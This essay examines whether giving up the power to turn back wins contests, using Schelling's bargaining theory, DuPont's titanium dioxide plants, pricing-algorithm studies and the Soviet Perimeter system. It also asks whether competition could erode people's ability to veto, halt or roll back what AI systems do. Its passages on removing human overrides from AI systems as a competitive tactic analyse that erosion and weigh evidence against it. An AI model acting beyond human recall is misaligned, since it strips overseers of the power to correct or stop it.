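# Does irreversible action win? Commitment, competition and the human power to undo what AI does

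## How giving up the power to turn back can win a contest

In the theory of bargaining and conflict, a commitment is an act by which a party makes it impossible or harmful for itself to abandon a course of action. The standard example is an army that lands on a hostile coast and destroys its own boats. The army has fewer options, but this may help it, because an enemy who sees that it cannot retreat may choose to retreat instead. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, gave the idea its modern form in the 1950s, and it is now a basic part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

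The idea now also applies to AI systems, which companies, armed forces and governments allow to act on their behalf. These organisations usually keep some undo capacity, meaning the practical ability of people to veto, halt, recall or roll back what a system does. Undo capacity protects against mistakes. But if parties that cannot turn back tend to win, a firm or state that keeps a stop button may lose ground to one that has given it up, and the safeguard may disappear without anyone deciding against it. That conclusion depends on several separate claims. The first, that giving up the power to turn back wins contests at all, holds only under conditions that are often left out of the famous stories.

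### The ships at Veracruz

The best-known story is about Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico from Cuba in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards. By his own account he ran his ships aground, though legend says he burned them. In *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, written in October 1520, Cortés explained that four of his men had confessed to a plot to seize a brigantine, kill its master and sail to Cuba to inform the governor, Diego Velázquez, whose authority Cortés had rejected. Others wanted to leave because the Spaniards were so few and the people of the country so many. Cortés feared that if the ships stayed afloat, his men would mutiny and leave him almost alone. He had the ships stranded on the pretext that they were unseaworthy, then marched inland with 15 horsemen and 300 foot soldiers, no longer afraid that the garrison at Veracruz would desert while he was away.

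The historian Navarrete (2019), in *Destruir las naves, una decisión estratégica*, calls the burning of the ships a romantic image invented centuries later. The Spaniards disabled the hulls and used some of the timber for the fort at Veracruz. They kept all the metal fittings, which they could not have replaced in Mexico, whereas wood was easy to find. A year and a half later they fitted the same pieces to a small fleet of brigantines for the siege of Tenochtitlan, the Mexica island capital. They could equally have used the fittings in ships bound for Cuba or Spain, so retreat was still possible, though it had become slow and difficult.

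The record also differs from the legend about whom the act was meant to influence. The reason Cortés gave concerned his own men, not the Mexica ruler Moctezuma, and a false story about rotten hulls was unlikely to impress an enemy. Participants later disagreed about whether the soldiers knew of the plan. Even with the ships, Cortés and his captains had little safety. As Navarrete points out, they were rebels who could be sentenced to death in Cuba, and only a conquest rich enough to win the king's pardon could save them. After three months on the coast, they also had strong ties with the people of Cempoala and knew of other enemies of the Mexica who would help. Those alliances explain the later victory at least as well as the loss of the ships does.

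Famous cases like these cannot show how often the gamble works, because later readers hear about failures less often than successes. An expedition that wrecks its ships and then perishes leaves few witnesses, and people are less likely to retell its story.

### Schelling's argument

A commitment aimed at a rival works differently from one aimed at one's own troops, and Schelling was the first to explain how. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) asks who backs up when two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver would rather reverse than stay there forever, and each knows this about the other. Each driver's choice depends on what he expects the other to do, so strength, skill and intelligence do not settle the matter. Schelling answered that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled, in *Bargaining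 as Binding Oneself*, that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself.

His example is the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would go higher. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he really would walk away. He shows the seller the contract. Unless the seller refuses out of spite, the house sells for $16,000, because the only alternative is no sale.

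Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes how much this changed game theory. Most game theorists of the 1950s studied what groups of players could achieve by cooperating, and assumed they could make binding agreements. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to rebuild the field in the 1960s, credited Schelling with pointing out that whether players can make firm commitments matters greatly to strategy.

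### The game of chicken

Game theorists usually present the argument through the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. Each can hold his course or yield by swerving. The payoffs below are illustrative; the first number in each cell is driver A's and the second is driver B's.

| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| A holds | 4, 0 | −6, −6 |

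If A expects B to yield, A does best by holding (4 against 2). If A expects B to hold, A does best by yielding (0 against −6). The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which one driver holds and the other yields, and the payoffs don't determine which driver gets the higher payoff.

The game has a third equilibrium, in which both drivers act at random. If B holds with probability p, A expects 4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p from holding and 2(1 − p) from yielding. The two are equal when p is one quarter. So without any commitment, each driver holds a quarter of the time and expects a payoff of 1.5, and they collide in one meeting out of sixteen.

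If A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching, B can choose only between 0 for yielding and −6 for colliding, so B yields. A gets 4 instead of an expected 1.5. Commitment also has the advantage of preventing the collision, because when everybody sees it in time, both sides know who will give way.

There are other means to that end besides throwing away the wheel. Myerson analyses a game closely related to chicken, in which two people can each claim or leave a valuable asset, and both lose something if they fight. This game, too, has two one-sided equilibria and a random one. He interprets the one-sided equilibria as ownership. If both people expect the first to claim and the second to defer, neither gains by acting otherwise. That expectation may come from custom, law or a shared idea of justice. A right-of-way sign at a narrow bridge creates the same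 kind of expectation among drivers, who can all still steer. Where rivals share such a rule, a party has much less to gain from making itself unable to stop.

Binding yourself to a position can backfire if the other side does the same before learning of your commitment. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by post, each able to make an offer binding by signing it. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are bound to incompatible offers and there is no sale. Similarly, if both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels, neither can swerve.

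Commitment stops being worthwhile once that risk is large enough. Suppose that with probability r the rival has already committed and the news has not arrived. A driver who commits now gets −6 if the rival has committed and 4 if not, for an average of 4 − 10r. A driver who waits to see gets 0 if the rival has committed, since he can still swerve, and otherwise plays the ordinary game for 1.5, for an average of 1.5(1 − r). Committing is better at r = 0.1, by 3 to 1.35, but worse at r = 0.5, where it averages −1 against 0.75 for waiting. The two averages are equal at r = 5/17, about 0.29. Above that level, the flexible driver, who can still change course, does better than the committed one.

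If both drivers can commit in secret and both reason in this way, each will commit with probability 5/17. If either were less likely to commit, the other would do better by committing, and if either were more likely to, the other would do better by waiting. Each driver then expects about 1.06, less than the 1.5 they would expect if neither could commit, even though either would benefit from being the only one able to commit. The share of meetings that end in a collision also rises, from 1/16 to 2/17.

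### What a commitment needs in order to work

The first condition is that the rival sees and believes the commitment. Game theorists call a threat or promise credible when the other side can see that its maker would carry it out. Schelling wrote that an unseen commitment is just "a needless surrender of flexibility", because it has all the disadvantages of being stuck and wins no concession.

The commitment must also come first. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. A buyer there who says "$16,000, cross my heart" wins, unless the seller has already shouted "$19,000". Schelling noticed the odd consequence that a person whom messages cannot reach may have the advantage, because the other side cannot deter him by committing first.

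The commitment must also be impossible to undo, which is harder to arrange than it looks. In the house sale, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses, so the contract only shifts the bargaining to someone else. Schelling was therefore interested in agents whose instructions nobody can change in time, such as a messenger already too far away to receive new orders, or a negotiator bound by a law that the legislature will not meet again to amend.

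Finally, the rival must still be able to respond, and yielding must be its better response. A rival driver who has also lost his steering wheel cannot swerve. A demand can also exceed what the other side can concede, and Schelling considered the resulting stalemate one of the tactic's standing risks. Even when the rival can adapt, the committed party has lost the chance to learn more before deciding. This is a serious loss when, for instance, a firm builds a factory before it knows how much its customers will buy.

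One of these conditions can be relaxed. Suppose that A keeps a recall, in the form of an emergency brake, and will use it if B does not swerve, but that the brake fails with probability h. If B holds, its expected payoff is 4(1 − h) − 6h, which is better than the 0 from yielding only when h is below 0.4. A brake that works half the time therefore still makes B yield, since holding would bring B −1 on average, and it prevents half of the collisions if B misjudges. If a collision were worse for B, at −96 instead of −6, any failure rate above 4 percent would make B yield. A perfectly reliable brake would ruin A's threat, because B would know that A will use it. But a party can gain from commitment without destroying every way back, as Cortés did when he kept a chest of ship's fittings, and that counts against the strongest version of the worry about AI.

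### Four different advantages

People who say that an AI system should act without human control may have any of four gains in mind. Only one of these, the yielding advantage, is the burned-bridges argument proper. A committed party has this advantage when a rival gives way because it sees that the committed party cannot. For example, if two trucks meet on a one-lane bridge and one visibly has no reverse gear, the other backs up.

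The speed advantage comes from not waiting for a human check. Suppose two dealers want the same used car. One lets his buyer sign on the spot, and that buyer gets the car while the other dealer's buyer is still phoning the office for approval. The slower dealer lost because he was too late, not because he backed down. The winner gave up the chance to approve the purchase beforehand, but he may well keep the right to return the car within the week.

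Having no recall channel gives a party a security advantage, because an enemy could jam, seize or imitate one. A courier with sealed orders to ignore all later messages cannot be fooled by a forged message. This protection works whether or not the enemy knows about the orders.

The trust advantage arises when customers or partners rely on something because nobody can withdraw it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, suggests an AI system that is bound to erase any private information people reveal to it. People may confide in it more readily than in a person, who cannot forget at will. As with the yielding advantage, the commitment has to be visible, but here the partners it attracts must see it. Such a commitment can also attract the wrong partners. The survey mentions the American restaurant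 chain Red Lobster, whose all-you-can-eat shrimp offer some observers blamed for its bankruptcy, as an example of a generous and inflexible promise that others could exploit.

The four should be kept apart because evidence for one may not be evidence for another. If a company removes human approval because it is slow, that doesn't show whether rivals back down when they face machines that cannot stop. Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents that act autonomously and adapt while in use to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop. That advantage comes from changing course quickly, unlike that of the driver without a steering wheel, who gains from being unable to change course. The remedies also differ. Being able to undo actions barely slows a fast system, but it can completely remove the advantage of making rivals yield if the rollback is reliable and rivals know about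 it.

### From one contest to a whole field

A win in a single contest would not by itself threaten undo capacity in general. For that, competition must reward irreversible action again and again until the alternatives have gone. This is the erosion argument, and it has five steps:

1. A party whose AI systems act beyond human recall does better in some contest than a party that keeps a veto, a stop or a rollback.
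2. The better result brings growth or survival: more customers, more capital, more territory, or simply staying in business when others fail.
3. Other parties imitate the practice, or those that decline to imitate it lose their place to those that do.
4. No common rule stops the spread. Laws, treaties, insurers and industry standards are absent, or too weak to outweigh the gain.
5. Across the field, people lose the practical ability to halt, recall or reverse what AI systems do.

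Each step can fail even if the one before it holds. A party may win most of its contests and still not grow if an occasional collision is ruinous; a firm that goes bankrupt in its tenth contest doesn't benefit from a good average over the first nine. Imitation can also undermine the gain that prompted it, because every new party that commits raises r, the chance of meeting a rival who is already bound. In the example above, commitment stopped being worthwhile once r passed 0.29. The speed advantage has no such built-in limit, because being faster than a slow rival remains useful however many fast rivals there are. Parties may also reach a common rule easily in one field but be unable to reach one in another. The fifth step depends on which power the parties gave up, since people may still be able to reverse actions the next day in a field where nobody approves them in advance.

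### Would the yielding advantage push people to delegate to AI?

Hammond and colleagues link Schelling's argument directly to the human power to intervene. They write that threats can help deter harmful acts, but that making them through AI agents takes the human out of the loop, which could be disastrous after a false alarm. They add that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, and that this increases the incentive to delegate to AI.

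The payoffs of chicken show why this is plausible. If a commander threatens to hold and the rival does not yield, holding brings the commander −6 and swerving brings 0. A rival who knows that a human can still swerve will expect him to, and will not take the threat seriously. A machine set to hold, with no override, removes the option to swerve, and the same reasoning has led people to consider automated nuclear retaliation. If several parties see the advantage of committing first, they may hurry to bind themselves in what Hammond and colleagues call a commitment race.

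The passage is modest evidence because it is a deduction from bargaining theory, supported by historical illustrations. Hammond and colleagues do not measure how often anyone has handed a decision to an AI system to make a rival back down. One of their illustrations shows a different problem, a veto that people had but did not use. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system. It was not irrevocable, and it was not meant to make a rival yield. A ban on irrevocable commitments would not stop people from failing to use the undo capacity they have.

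Hammond and colleagues leave room for AI systems to make commitments, and note that the ability to commit, used with care, generally strengthens whoever has it. They propose specifying the domains in which AI commitments are permissible, keeping humans at least partly involved where the stakes are high, and looking for ways AI systems could renegotiate a commitment fairly when circumstances change. The drawback of renegotiation, which follows from Schelling's third condition, is that a rival who expects it has less reason to give way.

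A harder question for the argument is whether anyone could see that an AI system is beyond recall. Everybody on the road can see a steering wheel fly out of a window, but an outsider cannot watch a firm delete a permission in its own software, or easily rule out a second, hidden override. Leskelä considers this problem for powerful future systems in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. Earlier writers on AI safety often imagined agents that would prove their intentions by reading each other's source code. Leskelä doubts this would work for systems produced by large-scale training, which may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. Even an agent that rebuilt itself to be readable could have altered something in its surroundings beforehand, and checking for that would take a lot of resources. Humans, who share an evolutionary history and are well adapted to judging one another,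 might be better at making credible promises than AI systems that different developers trained by different methods.

Leskelä sees possible ways around this difficulty, such as a much more capable arbitrator that the parties build together to verify commitments, though it might cost more to run than the agreements are worth. Such an arbitrator would help with threats as well as peaceful agreements, since both depend on being believed. Until something like it exists, a party that removes the human override from its AI system may act faster or close a channel that its enemies could use, but it will not make a rival back down unless the rival can independently confirm that the override is gone.

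## Firms that commit first: factory capacity and pricing algorithms

A rival can check a new factory far more easily than a deleted permission in another firm's software. The factory is visible and takes years to build, and its owner can recover little of the cost if plans change. Economists have therefore looked to heavy industry for real cases of Schelling's tactic. A firm that builds ahead of demand has already spent the money, so it will run the plant even at low prices, as long as they cover ore, fuel and wages. A rival that understands this expects low prices if it also builds, so it may decide not to.

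### DuPont's titanium dioxide plants

The best-known example is DuPont, an American chemical company. In 1972 it set out to supply nearly all the growth in American demand for titanium dioxide, the pigment that makes paint, paper and plastics white. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition authority, charged DuPont in April 1978 with attempting to monopolise the market, but dismissed the complaint in October 1980. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1980) reprint long extracts from DuPont's internal papers, which show in unusual detail how a firm decided whether to commit itself. Ghemawat (1984), in *Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, later brought the episode into economics.

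DuPont's plan rested on a cost advantage. The oldest way to make the pigment, the sulfate process, left about three and a half tons of waste for every ton of product. Most newer plants used chlorine to process rutile, a rich ore from eastern Australia, and left half a ton. Only DuPont could run the chlorine process on cheaper ores consisting mainly of ilmenite, which it had learned to do over several years of failed trials. This made little difference to costs until rutile ran short and its price rose from 65 Australian dollars in 1965 to 110 in 1972. At about the same time, environmental laws forced the sulfate producers to pay for pollution control. DuPont's managers later estimated that a competitor would need up to ten years to catch up.

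In May 1972 the pigments department proposed to use those years. It expected American demand to grow from 713,000 tons in 1971 to at least a million in 1980, and thought DuPont could raise its market share from about 31 percent to 56 percent by 1980 and 65 percent by 1985. DuPont had capacity for about 270,000 tons a year, and the plans that followed would have raised that to about 750,000. The whole industry had capacity for 770,000 tons, according to *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Ferrara.

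According to the slides, overbuilding was so dangerous because demand for pigment responded little to price. They put the price elasticity of demand at −0.3, which means that a price cut of about 10 percent would increase the quantity sold by only 3 percent. If DuPont and a rival both built large plants for the same future customers, both would lose heavily. Each wanted to expand only if the other held back, as in a game of chicken.

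In November 1973, DuPont announced its largest new plant, at De Lisle, Mississippi, to open by 1977. Kerr-McGee, a smaller producer, announced a 50,000-ton pigment plant in Alabama the following May, but postponed it indefinitely in October 1975. NL Industries, the second-largest producer, announced a plant but had not started building it by 1979. No American producer other than DuPont had begun a new titanium dioxide plant since 1970.

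DuPont's managers saw a yielding advantage in going ahead with De Lisle because they thought rivals were watching them. When they reviewed the project in 1975, they predicted that if DuPont dropped it, Kerr-McGee would build its plant and several others would expand too. A June 1976 paper noted that Kerr-McGee's decision could depend on DuPont's "announced plans and visible actions at De Lisle".

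The same papers also support a different explanation, that DuPont's rivals might have stayed small even if it had announced nothing. In 1977 DuPont calculated that Kerr-McGee would make more money selling its processed ore than turning it into pigment. It also thought the sulfate producers were more likely to close plants than to open them, because nobody had found a clean and affordable way to deal with their waste. Rosenbaum's *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing* combines the two explanations. It uses the industry's cost data to show that a firm with DuPont's technology could have expanded enough to hold the price at a level where rivals would not expand. The threat depended on DuPont's low costs, so a high-cost producer could not have copied it simply by building first.

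The FTC found DuPont's conduct reasonable because it was consistent with the company's technology and market opportunities. That finding settled whether the expansion was lawful, not whether rivals backed down in response.

After the recession of 1974 and 1975, demand stalled, and Americans used about as much titanium dioxide in 1977 as they had in 1972. DuPont's share of the market had reached 42 percent, but the company later lowered its forecast of its 1985 share from 65 percent to 55. It delayed the opening of De Lisle from 1977 to 1979. By December 1977 it had spent or committed 140 million dollars of the 182 million authorised for the plant, and managers chose to finish construction cheaply, with the option of mothballing the completed plant until demand recovered.

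DuPont could have cancelled its expansion at moderate cost for more than three years after announcing it, so it was less committed than the story of a bold move suggests. In July 1974 it released an initial 8 million dollars of an estimated 165 million, and it did not approve full funding until March 1977. Its executives seriously considered cancelling in 1975. Kerr-McGee shelved its plant during those years, so if DuPont's plans influenced that decision, they did so while DuPont could still turn back. The expansion paid off in the long run, or at least did no lasting damage. Plasteurope's *Major expansion plans for titanium dioxide up to 2014* lists De Lisle among five working sites of a company that regarded itself as the world's largest producer.

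### How common is building to deter?

One famous case is weak evidence of how firms usually behave. *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) examined investment in 38 chemical products and found that established producers rarely built spare capacity to keep newcomers out. The two groups generally invested in similar ways.

The cost of an idle plant is probably part of the reason. DuPont's managers believed that a plant the size of De Lisle was worth building only if it ran at a high rate within three or four years. But Lieberman's result does not show that the tactic fails when a firm tries it. The result also may not cover part of what DuPont did, since DuPont meant to fill its plants with new demand rather than leave them idle as a warning to rivals.

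A companion study of 39 products, *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987), found more mixed results. In concentrated industries, established firms invested faster after a newcomer arrived but cut back when another established firm expanded. Lieberman found no such difference in less concentrated industries. A visible expansion can therefore lead rivals to hold back or provoke them to invest more, and in concentrated industries the response depended on who was expanding.

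### When waiting is worth more

DuPont's trouble with weak demand illustrates the main drawback of committing early, which is that the firm must choose before it knows the market. A small model shows how large this drawback must be to outweigh the gain.

Two firms sell the same product and have no production costs. The price is a minus their total output, where a measures the strength of demand and has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of s. Suppose firm A fixes its output at q before anyone knows a. Firm B waits until it sees both q and a, then produces the amount that earns it most, (a − q)/2. The price is then also (a − q)/2, so A earns q(12 − q)/2 on average. This is largest at q = 6, where A earns an average of 18.

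If both firms wait until they know a, each produces a/3 at a price of a/3 and earns a²/9. The average of a² is 12² + s², so each earns (144 + s²)/9 on average. Uncertainty raises average profit because a firm that waits can sell more when prices are high and less when they are low. Each firm earns 17 from waiting at s = 3 and 20 at s = 6, compared with 18 from committing. Waiting and committing are equally profitable when 144 + s² = 162, so s = √18, or about 4.24.

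Suppose s is 6, with demand equally likely to be weak (a = 6) or strong (a = 18). In the strong market, A earns 36 whether it commits or waits. In the weak market, the 6 units A committed to produce drive the price to zero and A earns nothing, whereas it would have earned 4 by waiting. DuPont faced weak demand after planning for a strong market.

Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, studied this trade-off for competing firms in general. With linear demand and costs, they too found that flexibility can outweigh the advantage of moving first. The threshold depends on the assumptions. In the model above, it is about 35 percent of average demand, whatever that average is. If B's cost per unit is 0.5 higher than A's, the threshold for A rises to 4.42, while B should commit first only below 3.89. The low-cost firm should therefore commit in some markets where its rival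 should wait, which fits the DuPont case.

So far only A could commit. Now each firm openly chooses whether to fix its output early or wait, with s = 3. If both choose to fix early, they set their outputs at the same time, at 4 each. The table shows average earnings, with A's first.

| | B fixes early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A fixes early | 16, 16 | 18, 11.25 |
| A waits | 11.25, 18 | 17, 17 |

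When s = 3, each firm does better by committing early, whatever the other does, so both commit and earn 16, though both would earn 17 if they waited. When s = 6, a firm whose rival waits also prefers to wait, because it earns 20 rather than 18. The game theorists Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens studied contests in which players choose when to move. Using refined, evolutionary-style equilibrium concepts, they concluded that an outcome is viable only if no player has an incentive to move first. By that standard, mutual waiting is not viable when s = 3, because each firm would gain by committing first.

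### When the rival cannot see clearly

Schelling's first condition was that the rival sees the commitment. In 1995 the American economist Kyle Bagwell argued that even a very slight chance that the rival will misread the commitment can destroy the whole advantage of committing first. In a simple version of his argument, demand is fixed at a = 12 and A chooses between an aggressive output of 6 and an ordinary output of 4. B's best reply is to produce 3 if A produces 6, and 4 if A produces 4.

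| | B produces 3 | B produces 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A produces 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |
| A produces 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

If B sees A's output perfectly, A produces 6 and earns 18. Now suppose B only gets a report of A's output, and 5 percent of reports are wrong. If B is certain that A always produces 6, B will treat any report of 4 as an error and still produce 3. But then A can produce 4 and earn 20. B can work this out, so it can't be certain that A will produce 6. The only stable outcome in which neither firm acts at random is that both produce 4 and A earns 16. The same reasoning applies even if only one report in a million is wrong.

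Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997 that Bagwell had set aside outcomes in which players act at random. In this example, if A produces 6 in 95 percent of cases and 4 in the rest, a report of 4 is as likely to be true as false, so B has to take it seriously. B produces 3 when the report is 6. When the report is 4, it produces 4 in about 57 percent of cases and 3 in the others. Neither firm can do better by changing its behaviour, and A earns 17.83 on average, nearly the full 18. As the error rate falls towards zero, A's earnings approach 18. Van Damme and Hurkens also gave reasons to expect players to arrive at this outcome rather than Bagwell's.

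Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested Bagwell's prediction in a laboratory experiment published in 2000. Participants played a game much like Bagwell's example, in three versions that differed in how reliable the second player's information was. Once participants had experience of the game, Huck and Müller found no support for his prediction that the first mover's advantage vanishes.

The objection therefore seems weaker in practice than in theory, at least for small errors. In the example, however, the outcome that favours A exists only while fewer than one report in five is wrong. Satellite photographs of a building site are probably that accurate, but an outsider's guess about whether a company has removed the override from its software may well not be.

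### Pricing algorithms

Many online retailers now let software set their prices. A pricing algorithm is a weaker commitment than a factory because its owner can rewrite it. But the owner rewrites it much less often than it changes prices, so between rewrites a rival faces a fixed rule. These markets can therefore show whether a binding rule changes how rivals behave, but they don't test what happens when an AI system does irreversible harm, because a price can be changed back within the hour.

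For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from five large online retailers. The largest series, from a single retailer, has more than 1.5 million observations. Some retailers could change prices far more often than others and respond automatically to rivals' price changes. Brown and MacKay then built a model in which one firm reprices faster than its competitor. The slower firm knows that its rival will soon respond to any price cut, so it has less reason to make one.

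Suppose two firms each sell 12 minus twice their own price plus their rival's price, again with no costs. If both set prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. If a slow firm must set its price first and a fast firm then picks its best reply, the slow firm charges 4.29 and earns 32.1, while the fast firm charges 4.07 and earns 33.2. Both prices rise, and the fast firm has the lower price and the higher profit. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* explains that prices in the model lie between these two cases.

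Pricing algorithms reverse the result for factories. A firm that commits to a large output gains because its rival responds by producing less. But a firm that is stuck with its price lets its rival take some of its customers by charging slightly less. The faster firm therefore gains much more than the slower one, because it can change its price sooner.

A fast firm can do better still if it binds itself to a rule. Suppose its algorithm always matches the slow firm's price. The slow firm then sells 12 units minus its price, so it charges 6, and both firms earn 36. This is the price they would choose if they colluded, although they have agreed on nothing and the slow firm is only maximizing its own profit. The rule has to bind, however, because once the slow firm has set its price at 6, the fast firm would earn 40.5 by dropping to 4.5. If the slow firm expects that, it goes back to charging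 4.29.

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, analysed a more general version in which one firm has an algorithm that reprices faster than its rival and commits the firm to a pricing rule for several periods. The firm chooses the most profitable rule that its rival will still find it worthwhile to go along with. Brown and MacKay found that the firm can raise prices substantially on its own, even if its commitment is imperfect and its rival cares only about short-run profit and cannot collude. In theory, then, the firm gains by making its rival yield, and customers pay higher prices.

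### When managers can override the algorithm

Most firms that use pricing software keep a person who can overrule it. Matthew Leisten's 2022 working paper, *Algorithmic competition, with humans*, models competing algorithms whose managers can step in. This matters for the matching rule above, because a manager who sees the rival charging 6 will be tempted to undercut that price, and a rival who expects this will not charge 6.

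Suppose the manager overrides the matching rule with probability h and then charges whatever price is best that day. The slow firm's best price becomes (12 + 3h)/(2 + 1.5h). If the manager overrides the rule one time in ten, that price drops from 6 to 5.72, but the fast firm earns slightly more, 36.3 instead of 36, because it sometimes undercuts the slow firm. At three times in ten, the slow firm's price is 5.27 and the fast firm's earnings are back to 36. If the manager always overrides the rule, the slow firm's price is 4.29 and the fast firm earns 33.2. Any amount of overriding lowers prices, but it reduces the fast firm's profit only when it is frequent. As with the unreliable brake in the game of chicken, a firm can keep some power to intervene without losing the benefit of commitment.

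Experiments suggest that the firm that commits to a pricing algorithm may not be the one that gains. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, had people compete in markets of three firms. In some markets, an algorithm ran one of the firms using a version of tit-for-tat, which answers others' behaviour in kind. Prices were significantly higher than in markets with only human players, but the firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its two rivals, which benefited from the high prices without being tied to the rule. Few competitors would imitate a practice with that result, and without imitation the erosion argument stops at its second step. Knowing for certain that an algorithm was present made no significant difference, perhaps because participants could judge the rule well enough from how it behaved.

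Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared self-learning pricing algorithms with human players in the same market. With two firms, prices stayed level or rose as more of them used an algorithm. With three, algorithms weakened competition only if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. Werner set the number of firms using an algorithm, so his results show what happens once firms have delegated pricing, but not whether they would choose to.

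A more ordinary reason to remove the override is that managers may use it badly. At Zalando, a large European online retailer, algorithms set most prices and staff can overrule them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there, covering more than 700,000 products according to a summary of the study, *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*. They found that overrides can reduce profits, and that those in the first experiment, which a profit forecast had marked as likely to do badly, were especially harmful. Zalando could therefore gain by blocking the worst overrides and leaving the rest to its staff.

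In a similar case, *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2026) studied how managers at nine hotels respond to prices recommended by an outside company's algorithm. In a simulation based on the hotels' data, handing all pricing to the algorithm did significantly better than leaving the decision to managers. In both businesses the gain came from better prices, without any rival having to give way, so neither study supports the burned-bridges argument. But they show that a firm can have a commercial reason to remove human control even where commitment plays no part.

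Overrides also affect what an algorithm learns. Maxime Cohen and three co-authors point out, in a paper that the consultancy CRA summarised in *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), that each override changes the sales figures the algorithm uses to make its next recommendations. The effects of a manager's mistake or useful correction can therefore continue after the price itself has changed.

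People seem to want the power to override a pricing algorithm, and to delegate more to it when they have that power. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants acted as competing firms. Some could give full control to a self-learning algorithm at the start of each round of play, while others received its recommendations and could overrule them. An earlier summary of the paper gives delegation rates of 45 to 86 percent, with significantly more delegation when participants could override the algorithm. The algorithm was more collusive than humans when it played against itself, yet prices in both groups were lower than when people set them without help. A company that sells such software may be able to use an override button to win customers who would otherwise refuse to delegate at all.

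## Nuclear threats handed to a machine

Rivals take a pricing rule less seriously if a manager can override it. A nuclear threat is open to the same doubt, to a much greater degree, when a leader can decide not to launch. If the target has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate, carrying out the threat would probably destroy the country that made it. The target may therefore treat the threat as a bluff.

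The problem is smallest when a state threatens to answer a nuclear attack on its own territory, because by then it has less to lose, and greatest when a state uses a nuclear threat to take something. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the change. Sceptics cite the war that followed as a failure of nuclear blackmail. They include the political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reviews this debate.

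Schelling's remedy was the "threat that leaves something to chance". Instead of promising to start a nuclear war on purpose, a leader can raise the risk that one starts anyway by putting his forces on high alert or giving officers in the field the authority to launch. But Schwartz and Horowitz point out that, unless the equipment fails, somebody must still choose to launch. An automated system would remove that last choice once a leader had switched it on.

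### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. In the 1970s its planners feared that a sudden American strike would kill the leadership before anyone could order retaliation. Their answer was Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which worked roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, sent an activation message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles.
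2. A network of sensors then monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected an explosion, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and transferred launch authority to officers in a protected bunker.
5. Command rockets then flew over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting launch orders. The missiles could fire without any action by their own crews.

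The account of the activation message and the rockets comes from *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system. He also described a test on 13 November 1984, in which a command rocket launched from Kapustin Yar relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan. The missile left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but they seemed unremarkable.

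Accounts differ on how much the people in the bunker had to decide. Blair wrote that a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and that the rest was automatic. The journalist David Hoffman, quoted in The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*, described three duty officers who would have had to decide whether to launch the command rockets. In both accounts, leaders had to activate Perimeter beforehand and people in the bunker had to act before the rockets flew. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

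Some Soviet commanders worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience and pressed for a design run by computers instead, according to a review of Hoffman's book in Kirkus Reviews. They had some reason to worry. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (National Security Archive, 2009) includes a Soviet general's recollection that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, "trembled" when asked to push a button during a 1972 exercise, and checked with his defence minister that it really was an exercise. But the Soviets drew up plans for full automation and then abandoned them as too risky, according to remarks posted on Daily Kos (2009) that appear to be Hoffman's.

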